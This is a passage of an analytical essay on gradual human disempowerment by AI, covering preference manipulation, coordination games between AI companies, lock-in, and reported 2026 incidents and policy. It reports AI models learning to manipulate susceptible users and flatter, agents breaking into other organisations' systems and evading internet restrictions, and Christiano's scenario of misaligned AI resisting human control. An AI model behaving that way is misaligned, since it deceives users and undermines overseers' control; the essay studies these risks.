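In the town, people's preferences adapt because their options shrink. Preferences also depend on the books, news and conversation around people, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account AI comes to supply much of this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that AI will probably dominate the supply of culture, but he thinks people will control the demand for it as long as they have most of the money. He also describes how mistakes could correct themselves. People exploited by AI products would visibly do badly and lose status, and others, including later generations, would copy the people who gained status by choosing culture that helped them flourish.

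Kulveit replied that economists may treat consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so anyone with overwhelming power over what culture gets made also has power over what people will pay for. He pointed to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that take part in right-wing American debate on Twitter. The people who run them have almost no economic power, but he thinks they influence even Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

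Davidson replied that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and so will still control what shapes their preferences. He added that the ideas Kulveit meant had not stopped Musk from being exceptionally productive, and that an idea that left Musk constantly addicted to his phone would not make him successful, so it would not spread that way. Another participant doubted that ownership would help much, because people already produce clickbait for money, and companies that owned AI systems would compete to produce more of it.

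Another comment in the same discussion supports Davidson. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to its interests, partly because no writer on its own side was as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, people who want to defend human control could make equally entertaining work on a small budget, and audiences could choose it. This is a good reason to doubt that AI-made culture would simply drown out its critics, though it assumes that audiences would still find the case for human control appealing.

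Davidson's mechanism should work well against harms that fall on some people more than others. If one brother spends all day with a flattering chatbot and loses his job, the other can learn from it. But when a whole society loses influence together, nobody has avoided the harm for others to copy. The people who hand the most over to AI may even do best, as the haulage company did when it replaced its drivers. Copying successful people would then speed up the decline.

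Davidson describes something similar in the case he wrote against his own view. In it, people gain an advantage over one another by relying on AI that serves them poorly, and adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable. They say they don't care what happens in 20 years, or that AI's projects are as good a use of resources as any. They take warnings as attacks on their status. Davidson thinks changes on this scale are unlikely, partly because he expects people to live much longer, so new values could not spread by the older generation dying out. A critic replied that older people usually lose their cultural influence well before they die.

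### AI that changes the preferences it serves

AI can also change people's preferences because doing so improves its score. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues point out that most methods of training AI to satisfy people assume that their preferences stay the same. If preferences can change, a system can score well either by satisfying the ones people already have or by shifting them toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

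Suppose a news feed earns five points a day by showing a user what she likes now, but would earn eight a day if she became fond of conspiracy theories. Changing her tastes takes ten days, during which the feed earns only three points a day. It loses 20 points in that time, then makes up the loss within seven days by earning three extra points a day. Trying to change her tastes would therefore lower the feed's score over a week but raise it substantially over a year. Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the period over which a system plans can partly reduce unwanted influence. However, a system that plans over a short period can still change people by accident, and many useful tasks require planning further ahead.

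Asking the user doesn't settle whether the change in her preferences was bad, because she would have objected to it beforehand but is pleased with it now. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a well-behaved AI should do when preferences can change, such as serving the preferences a person started with. Every definition either allowed influence that seems undesirable or made the AI too cautious to be much use. An AI tutor, for example, would do its job poorly if it never changed what its students cared about.

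Later work suggests that ordinary training can produce this kind of behaviour. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users to get it. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them and treat the rest normally, so a check on typical users would have found little wrong. Because the users were simulated, we can't infer from this result how often commercial products manipulate people.

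People seem to reward flattery. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the AI's answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its next model on those ratings would make that model more flattering.

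A system that scores better when people's preferences change poses a harder problem than the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Nobody gained from the fox's change of mind, and he would presumably have eaten the grapes if they had fallen within reach. The system will keep trying to change people's preferences, and could undo any second thoughts they have.

### Whether contented people have lost anything

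Some people would not count it as a harm if everyone lived well but had little control over the future. Almost everyone today has little personal influence over the economy or the state, and many people are happy. Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI really served people, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake.

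Kulveit and colleagues concede part of this. They describe a future in which human culture flourishes as never before but matters less and less, and compare it with the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. They call such an outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but object that people would be much less able to steer what came next. They also argue that if people could no longer direct the economy's resources to their own ends, enormous human potential would go to waste, even if the quality of life never fell.

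The appeal to wasted potential will convince people who count good things that never happen as a loss. Someone who thinks every wrong needs a victim can fairly ask who the victim is if everybody alive is content and has good reason to be. If people understood what they had given up, could have it back, and still didn't want it, societies would have nothing to correct. People's failure to object would weaken the argument from slowness only if it happened because they couldn't get their influence back or because something had shaped what they wanted.

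A better reason to worry about contented people without influence is that they would be at the mercy of others, which is a concern however much the future could contain. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes. People who live well only because AI systems or their owners treat them well would be in much the same position. They might have no complaint for decades. If the treatment then got worse, they would probably see the harm at once, but they would be unable to do anything about it, having lost the means while they were still happy.

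## Whether those who see the harm would act

The owner of a haulage company may dislike what driverless lorries are doing to his trade and still buy them because his competitors already have. A driver who has lost his job may be furious and still stay away from a protest because he expects nobody else to turn up. The argument from slowness depends on enough people like these acting, so extra years help only if they make action more likely.

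### The resistance that gradual scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects a good deal of resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity*, he criticises two accounts of slow decline, Kasirzadeh's and that of Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes the danger worse, such as lobbying by firms that have grown rich by replacing people. He finds very little in either account about how damage can also provoke a reaction that limits it. Judging by earlier technological upheavals, he thinks people are unlikely to slide smoothly into powerlessness, at least without attempts at revolt.

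People can react before anyone proves that AI caused the harm, because they respond to what they believe is happening. A sound bank, for example, can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička points out that if the public blames AI for redundancies, it matters less whether bad management was the real cause. This partly answers the worry that a slow loss of influence would be too hard to demonstrate, though people who act without proof may also act against the wrong thing.

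Anger can turn into organised action. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He expects AI to set "AI-loyalists", who depend on the industry for their living, against people who have lost work or autonomy. Many workers at risk today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI.

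Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global decline, but some countries might keep people in charge for longer and give the others a point of comparison. Psychology could make people either more or less likely to resist. People tend to want a freedom back when they feel someone is taking it away, a response psychologists call reactance. But they also grow attached to machines that keep them company, and Jedlička thinks some of them would defend AI politically.

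His most unusual claim is that the expectation of extremely advanced AI could cause an upheaval before anyone builds it. He calls this a *social singularity*, by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress abruptly transforms the world. If enough people believed that point was near, they might halt or redirect AI development and so prevent the transformation they expected.

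These are good reasons to expect conflict, but conflict does not always correct anything. The Luddites lost, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought their riots kept threshing machines from returning on the old scale. Jedlička accepts that suppressing an uprising may strengthen a government and delay change for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias in the record of technological traps societies have escaped.

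### Why anger can take years to spread

Revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with a simple model. Suppose each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, another needs one, a third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person who needed one needs two instead. The first person starts, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost equally angry, but an observer would probably conclude that the second one was content.

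A sudden disaster can get a crowd past this kind of gap, because it angers many people on the same day and shows them that others are angry too. A slow decline tends to anger people one at a time, and the first to protest may give up before anyone joins them. But a decline that lasts 30 years also gives a movement many chances to start. Jedlička thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning.

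### Reform that misses its target

Jedlička's criticism does not apply to Christiano, who includes popular movements for reform in *What failure looks like* but expects them to be badly directed. Suppose the residents of the town with the automated police system vote out their mayor after years of unanswered calls. The new mayor promises that every call will get an answer within a minute, and the system meets the target with a recorded message. The residents saw the harm and acted, but their action only gave the system a new score to optimise.

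If Christiano is right that a state that slows AI down falls behind its rivals, countries that adopt well-directed reforms will lose influence to those that don't, unless enough countries can slow down together.

### Two companies that could both hold back

*Competitive pressure* is the loss an actor expects from holding back while its rivals do not. Suppose that in each round, two AI companies choose whether to restrain themselves, for example by leaving certain decisions to people, or to continue as before. The table shows the points a company gets per round.

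| | Its rival restrains itself | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| The company continues | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets three points if both hold back and one if both continue. But whatever its rival does, a company gets one more point by continuing than by holding back. If they play only once, both will continue, even if their managers fully understand the harm and wish both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

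Playing repeatedly can change the outcome. Suppose each company restrains itself until it catches the other cheating, and from then on always continues. A company that cheats gains one extra point in that round, but then gets one point instead of three in every later round. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round's points compared with this round's, so that points two rounds away get a weight of w². Cheating does not pay if

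2w + 2w² + 2w³ + … ≥ 1

This is true if *w* is at least 1/3. Even a rather short-sighted company would keep to the agreement, provided that its rival noticed any cheating before the next round. If a company can cheat for *n* rounds before its rival responds, restraint holds only if

wⁿ ≥ 1/3

When cheating goes unseen for four rounds, *w* has to be at least 0.76. For twelve rounds, it has to be at least 0.91.

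The weight *w* depends on how patient a company is and how likely the game is to continue. If a company thinks there is a 30% chance each round that somebody will win the race outright, its *w* can't be more than 0.7. At 0.7, companies can sustain restraint if they detect cheating within three rounds, but not if it takes them four.

Companies that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose by cheating, so a slow failure might favour restraint. But slowness also puts the harm further away. If a company gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before, a loss 20 years away counts for about 12% of its size (0.9²⁰). Managers who would refuse to cause a disaster next year might accept a much larger one in 20 years.

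A law could solve the problem without requiring the companies to be patient. If the government fines a company two points for continuing, a company that continues alone gets two points instead of four, less than the three it would get by holding back too. If both continue, each gets minus one, less than the zero it would get by holding back alone. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law against something it is still doing.

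The game also assumes that both companies are worse off when both continue. In the version of slow failure that Davidson finds more plausible, a few people keep their power, and these may well include the companies' owners. If the owners each got four points when both companies continued, they would face no dilemma, and the people who lost out would not be players in the game.

### Whether a few powerful people could agree

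In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that leaders could prevent a decline that threatened them too, because they are in a repeated game. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power if truthful AI advisers warned them it was about to happen. Only a few companies and states lead in AI, so not many people need to agree. Governments can regulate the companies, and AI could help everyone negotiate. As a last resort, he suggests, leaders could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems competed for them, then take control of the proceeds.

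An agreement is less likely to hold when more parties have to keep it. If each of two companies has an independent 95% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that both do is about 90%. With 20 companies, the chance that all do is about 36%. In the opposing case that Davidson himself wrote out, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of senior people who would have to agree. These people have only weak selfish reasons to stop, because they don't expect to die.

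Davidson's opposing case also includes obstacles that would remain with only two parties. Leaders may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides because they think the other side has done terrible things. One country's AI may also be unable to tell whether another's will keep a promise without inspecting the code and data used to build it. The second country won't allow this because it fears the inspecting AI will pass on its secrets. Without inspection, cheating stays hidden for longer, so the parties must be more patient for restraint to last. Davidson grants that agreement might be hard, but still expects power to be concentrated in fewer hands than in this story, which would make agreement easier.

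Kulveit doubted that a few dozen people control a large state or company. He thought the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than directs it. For example, the British state does many things in the King's name, but the King decides very few of them. AI systems in a ministry might similarly serve the ministry's interests over the minister's. In reply, Davidson asked why ministers would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

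Another participant in the discussion pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed, before later monarchs gave up most of their remaining power without a fight. This supports Jedlička's view that people resist when they lose power. It is less encouraging about whether resistance succeeds, because both kings could see what they stood to lose and fought to keep it, but failed.

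### A process that nobody steers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) gives a reason why agreement among leaders might not be enough. His story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that lets managers automate most of their own work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, because they can negotiate faster than people can. Eventually they form a "production web", a network of companies that can mine, build and manufacture without anything from outside it.

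Goods become cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming consumers. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.

In the third of Critch's three versions of the story, regulators respond much as the argument from slowness predicts, and demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing and how it will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules too or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

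All three versions end with human extinction because competitors replace anyone who drops out. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. He therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as aligning or regulating particular systems and companies.

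Critch wrote all three versions, so their shared ending does not show that events would really end that way. One objection is that a company with well-aligned AI could automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished. This objection is strong for people who own shares but weaker for everyone else. Critch thinks the problem is tractable and notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

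His account is most convincing about the companies that use AI. Hauliers, law firms and supermarkets are too numerous to negotiate with one another, and each will feel competitive pressure even if the leading AI developers slow down. Those developers are few enough to negotiate, as the makers of CFCs were when governments agreed the Montreal Protocol.

### What the developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The game predicts this when a company doesn't trust its rivals to hold back.

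OpenAI and Anthropic became more cautious after their own AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. METR found that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then suspended some of their training for weeks. In September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

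These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the game, in which a company that holds back alone gets nothing. OpenAI held back for a while and was still one of the leading developers afterwards. But a short pause requires a company to give up less than permanent restraint would, and both companies' leaders were soon asking for rules that would bind everyone. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed with his staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, but that agreement might be difficult.

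OpenAI gave one reason for the difficulty in its statement of 30 November: it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. As a step towards a common measure, it published figures for its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text, even though rivals could learn something from them. Amodei wants every leading developer to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to do so. In the game, both steps shorten how long a company can cheat unseen, so agreements can hold even when companies are less patient.

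Amodei also hopes that competition can encourage good behaviour. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This would solve the game on its own only if holding back brought a company more than one extra point in recruits and customers. But the recruits came because Anthropic was doing something its rivals were not, so the benefit would shrink as the rivals copied it. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that stays near the front to set an example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

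The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in that essay, is the best evidence that a company will act without an emergency. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. Smaller experiments continued, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), which would recover some of the lost time. The delay could be extended if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement, so it now has many more shareholders who may object to the cost.

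Anthropic wants the law to require more than the company does on its own. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei proposes making every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, except for safety work. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and he describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Proposing a strict law is much easier than obeying one, but the gap is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants to hold back and fears doing it alone.

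### What governments agreed

Governments moved quickly too. On 29 September 2026, less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord could make cheating harder to hide if the auditors publish their findings, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so nobody can be fined under it for continuing.

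The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. The agreement is an achievement for two rivals and supports Davidson's point that only a few leaders need to talk. But neither government can learn from an accident report whether the other is holding back. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

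Most of these measures followed sudden incidents or fears of rapid self-improvement, and would do little about a slow failure. A developer could comply with all of them while selling driverless lorries to the haulage company and an automated benefits system to a ministry. Even Anthropic's delay, which no incident prompted, was mainly for work on security and alignment. The events of 2026 therefore show that companies and governments can respond within weeks when AI breaks into somebody's computers, but are much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a slow loss of influence.

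### Public opposition

American states have acted without waiting for Congress. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to require more. These laws are some evidence against the third version of Critch's story, in which strict places loosen their rules to keep up. But they require fairly little of the companies, so they are a weak test of whether a state would keep a rule that cost it a lot of business.

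Disputes over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are better evidence for Jedlička's view. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complained about electricity bills, water use and noise without needing a disaster to alert them. They could see what was coming, they lived close to one another, and the developers often needed permission from officials the residents had elected.

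These disputes also fit Christiano's prediction that reform will be badly directed. A company that can't build in one county may build in the next, and the residents who stopped it may still have an AI system deciding their benefits claims. Once a data centre is running, the law protects its owner, so even a large majority of citizens can't easily get it switched off and would have to persuade legislators to change the law. But if enough places refused new data centres, computing would become more expensive and firms would have less reason to replace people with AI, even if the residents had only been worried about their electricity bills.

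## Whether the course could still be changed

By the time people notice a slow decline, object to it and agree to act, a haulage company may have sold its old lorries and its drivers may have retired. Going back could then cost far more than it would have 20 years earlier, or be impossible. *Lock-in* is a state in which leaving a course has become too costly or impossible, even if people want to leave.

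### What makes a course hard to leave

The haulage company has already paid for its driverless lorries and can't recover the money. Keeping them now costs only fuel and repairs, whereas going back to drivers means buying lorries with cabs.

Skills disappear too. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads. Almost everyone who had made it in the 1980s had left, and the factory had kept few records. Relearning the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

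Other businesses have come to depend on the lorries. Warehouses have built loading bays that no human driver could use, so the company can't return to human drivers unless the warehouses change too. The lorries' makers will also defend an arrangement they profit from, as the lead industry did.

All of this makes changing course harder, but a determined society could still do it. Losing the power to decide is worse, because then the society could not change course no matter how much it was willing to sacrifice. A government reaches that point when it can order a change but no person or machine will carry out the order.

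### Increasing returns

Lock-in can begin by chance. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that get better as more people adopt them, a property economists call *increasing returns*. An early version of his work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes an island where cars have just arrived and no rule sets which side of the road to use. Once enough drivers happen to choose one side, everyone else follows, and paying a few drivers to switch would achieve nothing.

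His model also works when people disagree about what they want. Suppose half the towns prefer software that helps human officials decide benefits claims, and half prefer software that decides the claims itself. A town gets ten points from the kind it prefers and six from the other. It also gets one point for every town that has already bought the same kind, because the makers learn from each customer. The towns choose one at a time, in random order.

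At first each town buys what it prefers. But if the automated kind happens to get five customers ahead, even a town that prefers human officials does one point better by buying it. From then on every town buys it, and the lead keeps growing. At the start, a subsidy of a few points could have decided which kind won. Once the lead reaches 50, it would take a subsidy of more than 46 points to get even a town that prefers human officials to choose them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that the winner need not be the more efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

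The result depends on the software continuing to improve with each sale. If it stopped improving after three customers, no lead would outweigh a town's preference, and both kinds would survive.

### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes, who designed an early typewriter, rearranged its keys so that the metal arms that struck the paper would jam less often. By the mid-1890s engineers had found other ways to prevent jamming, and some makers offered a more sensible layout, but the industry still settled on QWERTY.

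David's explanation is touch typing, which developed in the late 1880s on QWERTY machines. Firms wanted typewriters that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most firms had. Because manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply and typists couldn't easily learn a new layout, manufacturers built machines to suit the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take her new skill to another firm. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

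*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page about the layout's history, calls the Navy experiments biased at best. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak himself apparently helped oversee them, though his supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of fudging facts too.

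If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY shows that a standard can last for a century, but not that people can be trapped with a bad one. An optimist can add that people put up with QWERTY because the alternative is hardly any better, and that they would make the effort to leave something that did them serious harm. That depends on how fast the difficulty of leaving grows compared with the harm.

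### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argues that a technology is usually easy to change while it is new, but people can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

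This is the main difficulty with Davidson's advice to leave gradual disempowerment until later. He is probably right that people will understand it better once it has started, but they may also find it harder to stop. Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that are easy to reverse and to keep alternatives going, since nobody can foresee every mistake. A government following Collingridge might keep a few benefits offices under human control, even if they cost more to run.

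### A window that closes

Suppose a country hands its benefits decisions to an AI system. In year *t*, the system's faults cost claimants £10*t* million, so the country would gain that amount that year by abandoning the system. Abandoning it in year *t* costs £10 × 1.3ᵗ million, because each year more experienced staff retire and more services come to rely on it. Ministers will abandon it only if the first year's gain covers this cost.

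| Year | Gain from leaving (£ million) | Cost of leaving (£ million) | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13.0 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 16.9 | Yes |
| 5 | 50 | 37.1 | Yes |
| 7 | 70 | 62.7 | Yes |
| 8 | 80 | 81.6 | No |

If ministers count one year of gains, leaving the system is worthwhile from year 2 to year 7. In year 8 they keep it, even though it does more harm than ever. A country would therefore be in time if it took six years to respond, but not if it took eight. Counting five years of gains would extend the period in which leaving is worthwhile by only nine years, to year 16.

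Slowness keeps the window for leaving open longer only if lock-in slows down as well. If everything happened at a third of the speed, the window would stay open until year 23, which broadly fits the argument from slowness. But if only the harm grew at a third of the speed, while staff retired and other services adapted as quickly as before, leaving would not be worthwhile in any year, because the harm would be too small to justify leaving while it was still relatively easy to do so.

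These figures are invented, and real costs of leaving may stop rising, since retirements can't add to them once all the staff have retired. If the cost levelled off at £100 million, leaving would be worth the cost again from year 11. Lock-in that comes only from cost may therefore end once the harm is bad enough, but people would have to live with the harm until then and would still need the power to leave.

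### Taking work back from AI

In a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. One is that they would have nobody comparable to give it to. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people may have no good way to opt out, even if they worry about its overall effect on the world.

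The other is that the AI systems could stop them. Christiano imagines a world with ten billion people and perhaps 100 billion AI systems about as capable as people. If those systems turned out to have different goals, they might already have taken over the means by which people could have chosen to delegate to someone else. Unless people are very careful, he also expects AI to be running most of the militaries that matter.

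Christiano doesn't expect people to resist much. He compares them to someone who is very rich on paper but whose orders to subordinates never have any effect, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible. If they did resist strongly, he thinks violent conflict might result.

The lack of an alternative would be a problem even if every AI system followed instructions. A ministry could switch off an obedient benefits system tomorrow, but it would then have to find and train thousands of officials. That would be expensive, but a country could afford it. Only Christiano's second reason makes the loss permanent, and it requires AI that is misaligned and willing to resist. It therefore supports his version of slow failure much better than Kulveit and colleagues' version, in which the AI may be obedient.

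He also guessed that AI would go from doubling what people can get done to making human labour obsolete in only one to five years. If so, the period in which people could still do the work themselves would be shorter than the time the EU took to go from proposing its AI Act to applying its main duties.

### Citizens whom the state can do without

In Kulveit and colleagues' version, the obstacle is instead that most citizens may have no way to make AI's owners or the government change course, even if AI obeys its owners. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Protest often works because police and soldiers can refuse orders. Many Filipino soldiers did so in 1986 when President Marcos sent them against a crowd, and he fled the country within days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would remove this check, and that AI surveillance might let a state predict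 unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, one of their co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview. He expects people without jobs to turn to activism, since they would have plenty of time and no other way to influence the government. He thinks they would then lose their freedom to protest, partly because no state could allow as much disruption as democracies do now if 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day. A government would also have less reason to let people move about freely once it no longer needed them to get to work.

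The obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden onto the state, which then has economic power over the citizens who live on its payments. Duvenaud adds that if the total to be shared is fixed, one group's gain is another's loss, so people have a reason to want their neighbours to have less political influence. He concedes that they might instead campaign together for a larger total.

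Influence may not depend so heavily on labour. Pensioners don't work, yet they are among the best-protected groups in most democracies because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs its workers and soldiers. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state becomes somewhat less dependent on its citizens, which is a reason to build them early. There is no example yet of a democracy that could do without its citizens entirely.

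### Beliefs that AI repeats back to people

People could also get stuck because AI keeps confirming what they already think. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of lock-in, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that her local river is clean. The chatbot learns from its users and later tells her that the river is clean. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion, and she becomes more certain. The chatbot then learns from her greater certainty.

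In their mathematical model, one AI system exchanges views with N − 1 people. The AI discounts each person's stated certainty by a factor λ₁, and each person discounts the AI's by λ₂. A value of 1 means no discount. Everyone keeps making honest observations of their own, but the group still settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, this happens if both factors are slightly above 0.1, so the AI and its users need to trust each other only a little. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model, the group converged on the truth with the left-hand side at 0.9, but on something false in all 15 runs at 1.1. The threshold is harder to reach in large populations than it appears from the formula, because people tend to give each person's view less weight as the group grows.

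Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an expert they all consulted. The expert's views were a summary of the simulated people's own views. On all four topics, opinions that started far apart ended up clustered near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because the same model simulated everyone and the simulated people never encountered any new facts.

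They also analysed about 838,000 real conversations that some 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. If the feedback loop exists, people's messages about morality, politics and religion should become less varied, especially after an update trained on newer human data. The results were mixed. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three updates. Among the heaviest users, all six versions of the test pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

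Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A year of conversations could not have shown lock-in, because the range of ideas people raise may widen again the next year. The model is more useful as a warning about what to avoid. For example, a developer that trains its systems on users' opinions could check how many of those opinions came from its own systems.

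### What owners and voters would keep

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson replies that people would still own the AI systems. If the systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to their owners. If they do earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, and governments could tax away more than half of anything left over. The people who hold formal power over the state would also keep that power, even if most others lost influence.

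He also proposes a way to avoid permanent dependence on the state. A government could use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only each year's returns. People would then have an income that the government didn't have to keep renewing.

Kulveit objected that property and taxation both rely on the state to enforce them, so more would depend on the state than before. Davidson asked why, since people already rely on it completely. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That answer seems right. Davidson's plan would protect people from a government that forgot to pay them, but not from one that decided to take their investments.

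The same participant complained that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI. Even where investing is legal, people need money to buy shares, and those about to lose their wages tend to have the least. Duvenaud is also unsure that owning assets is enough. The English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small share of AI's output forever.

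### Technologies that people have abandoned

Societies do sometimes leave a technology they seemed stuck with. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, a real case of Arthur's island. In a 1955 referendum, more than 80% of voters wanted to keep driving on the left, but parliament later decided to change, and the whole country moved to the right on one September morning. Paying individual drivers to switch would have caused crashes, but a government could order everyone to switch at once. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. Societies also moved away from lead and CFCs, which had been deeply entrenched.

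These cases are good evidence that sunk investment and mutual dependence cannot keep a society on one course forever. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a society loses the power to decide, because in every case the government still had enough formal authority to change course by giving an order and expecting people to obey it. Swedish drivers did not control parliament, and British coal companies did not run the ministry that was closing their customers' power stations.

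### How kings lost their power

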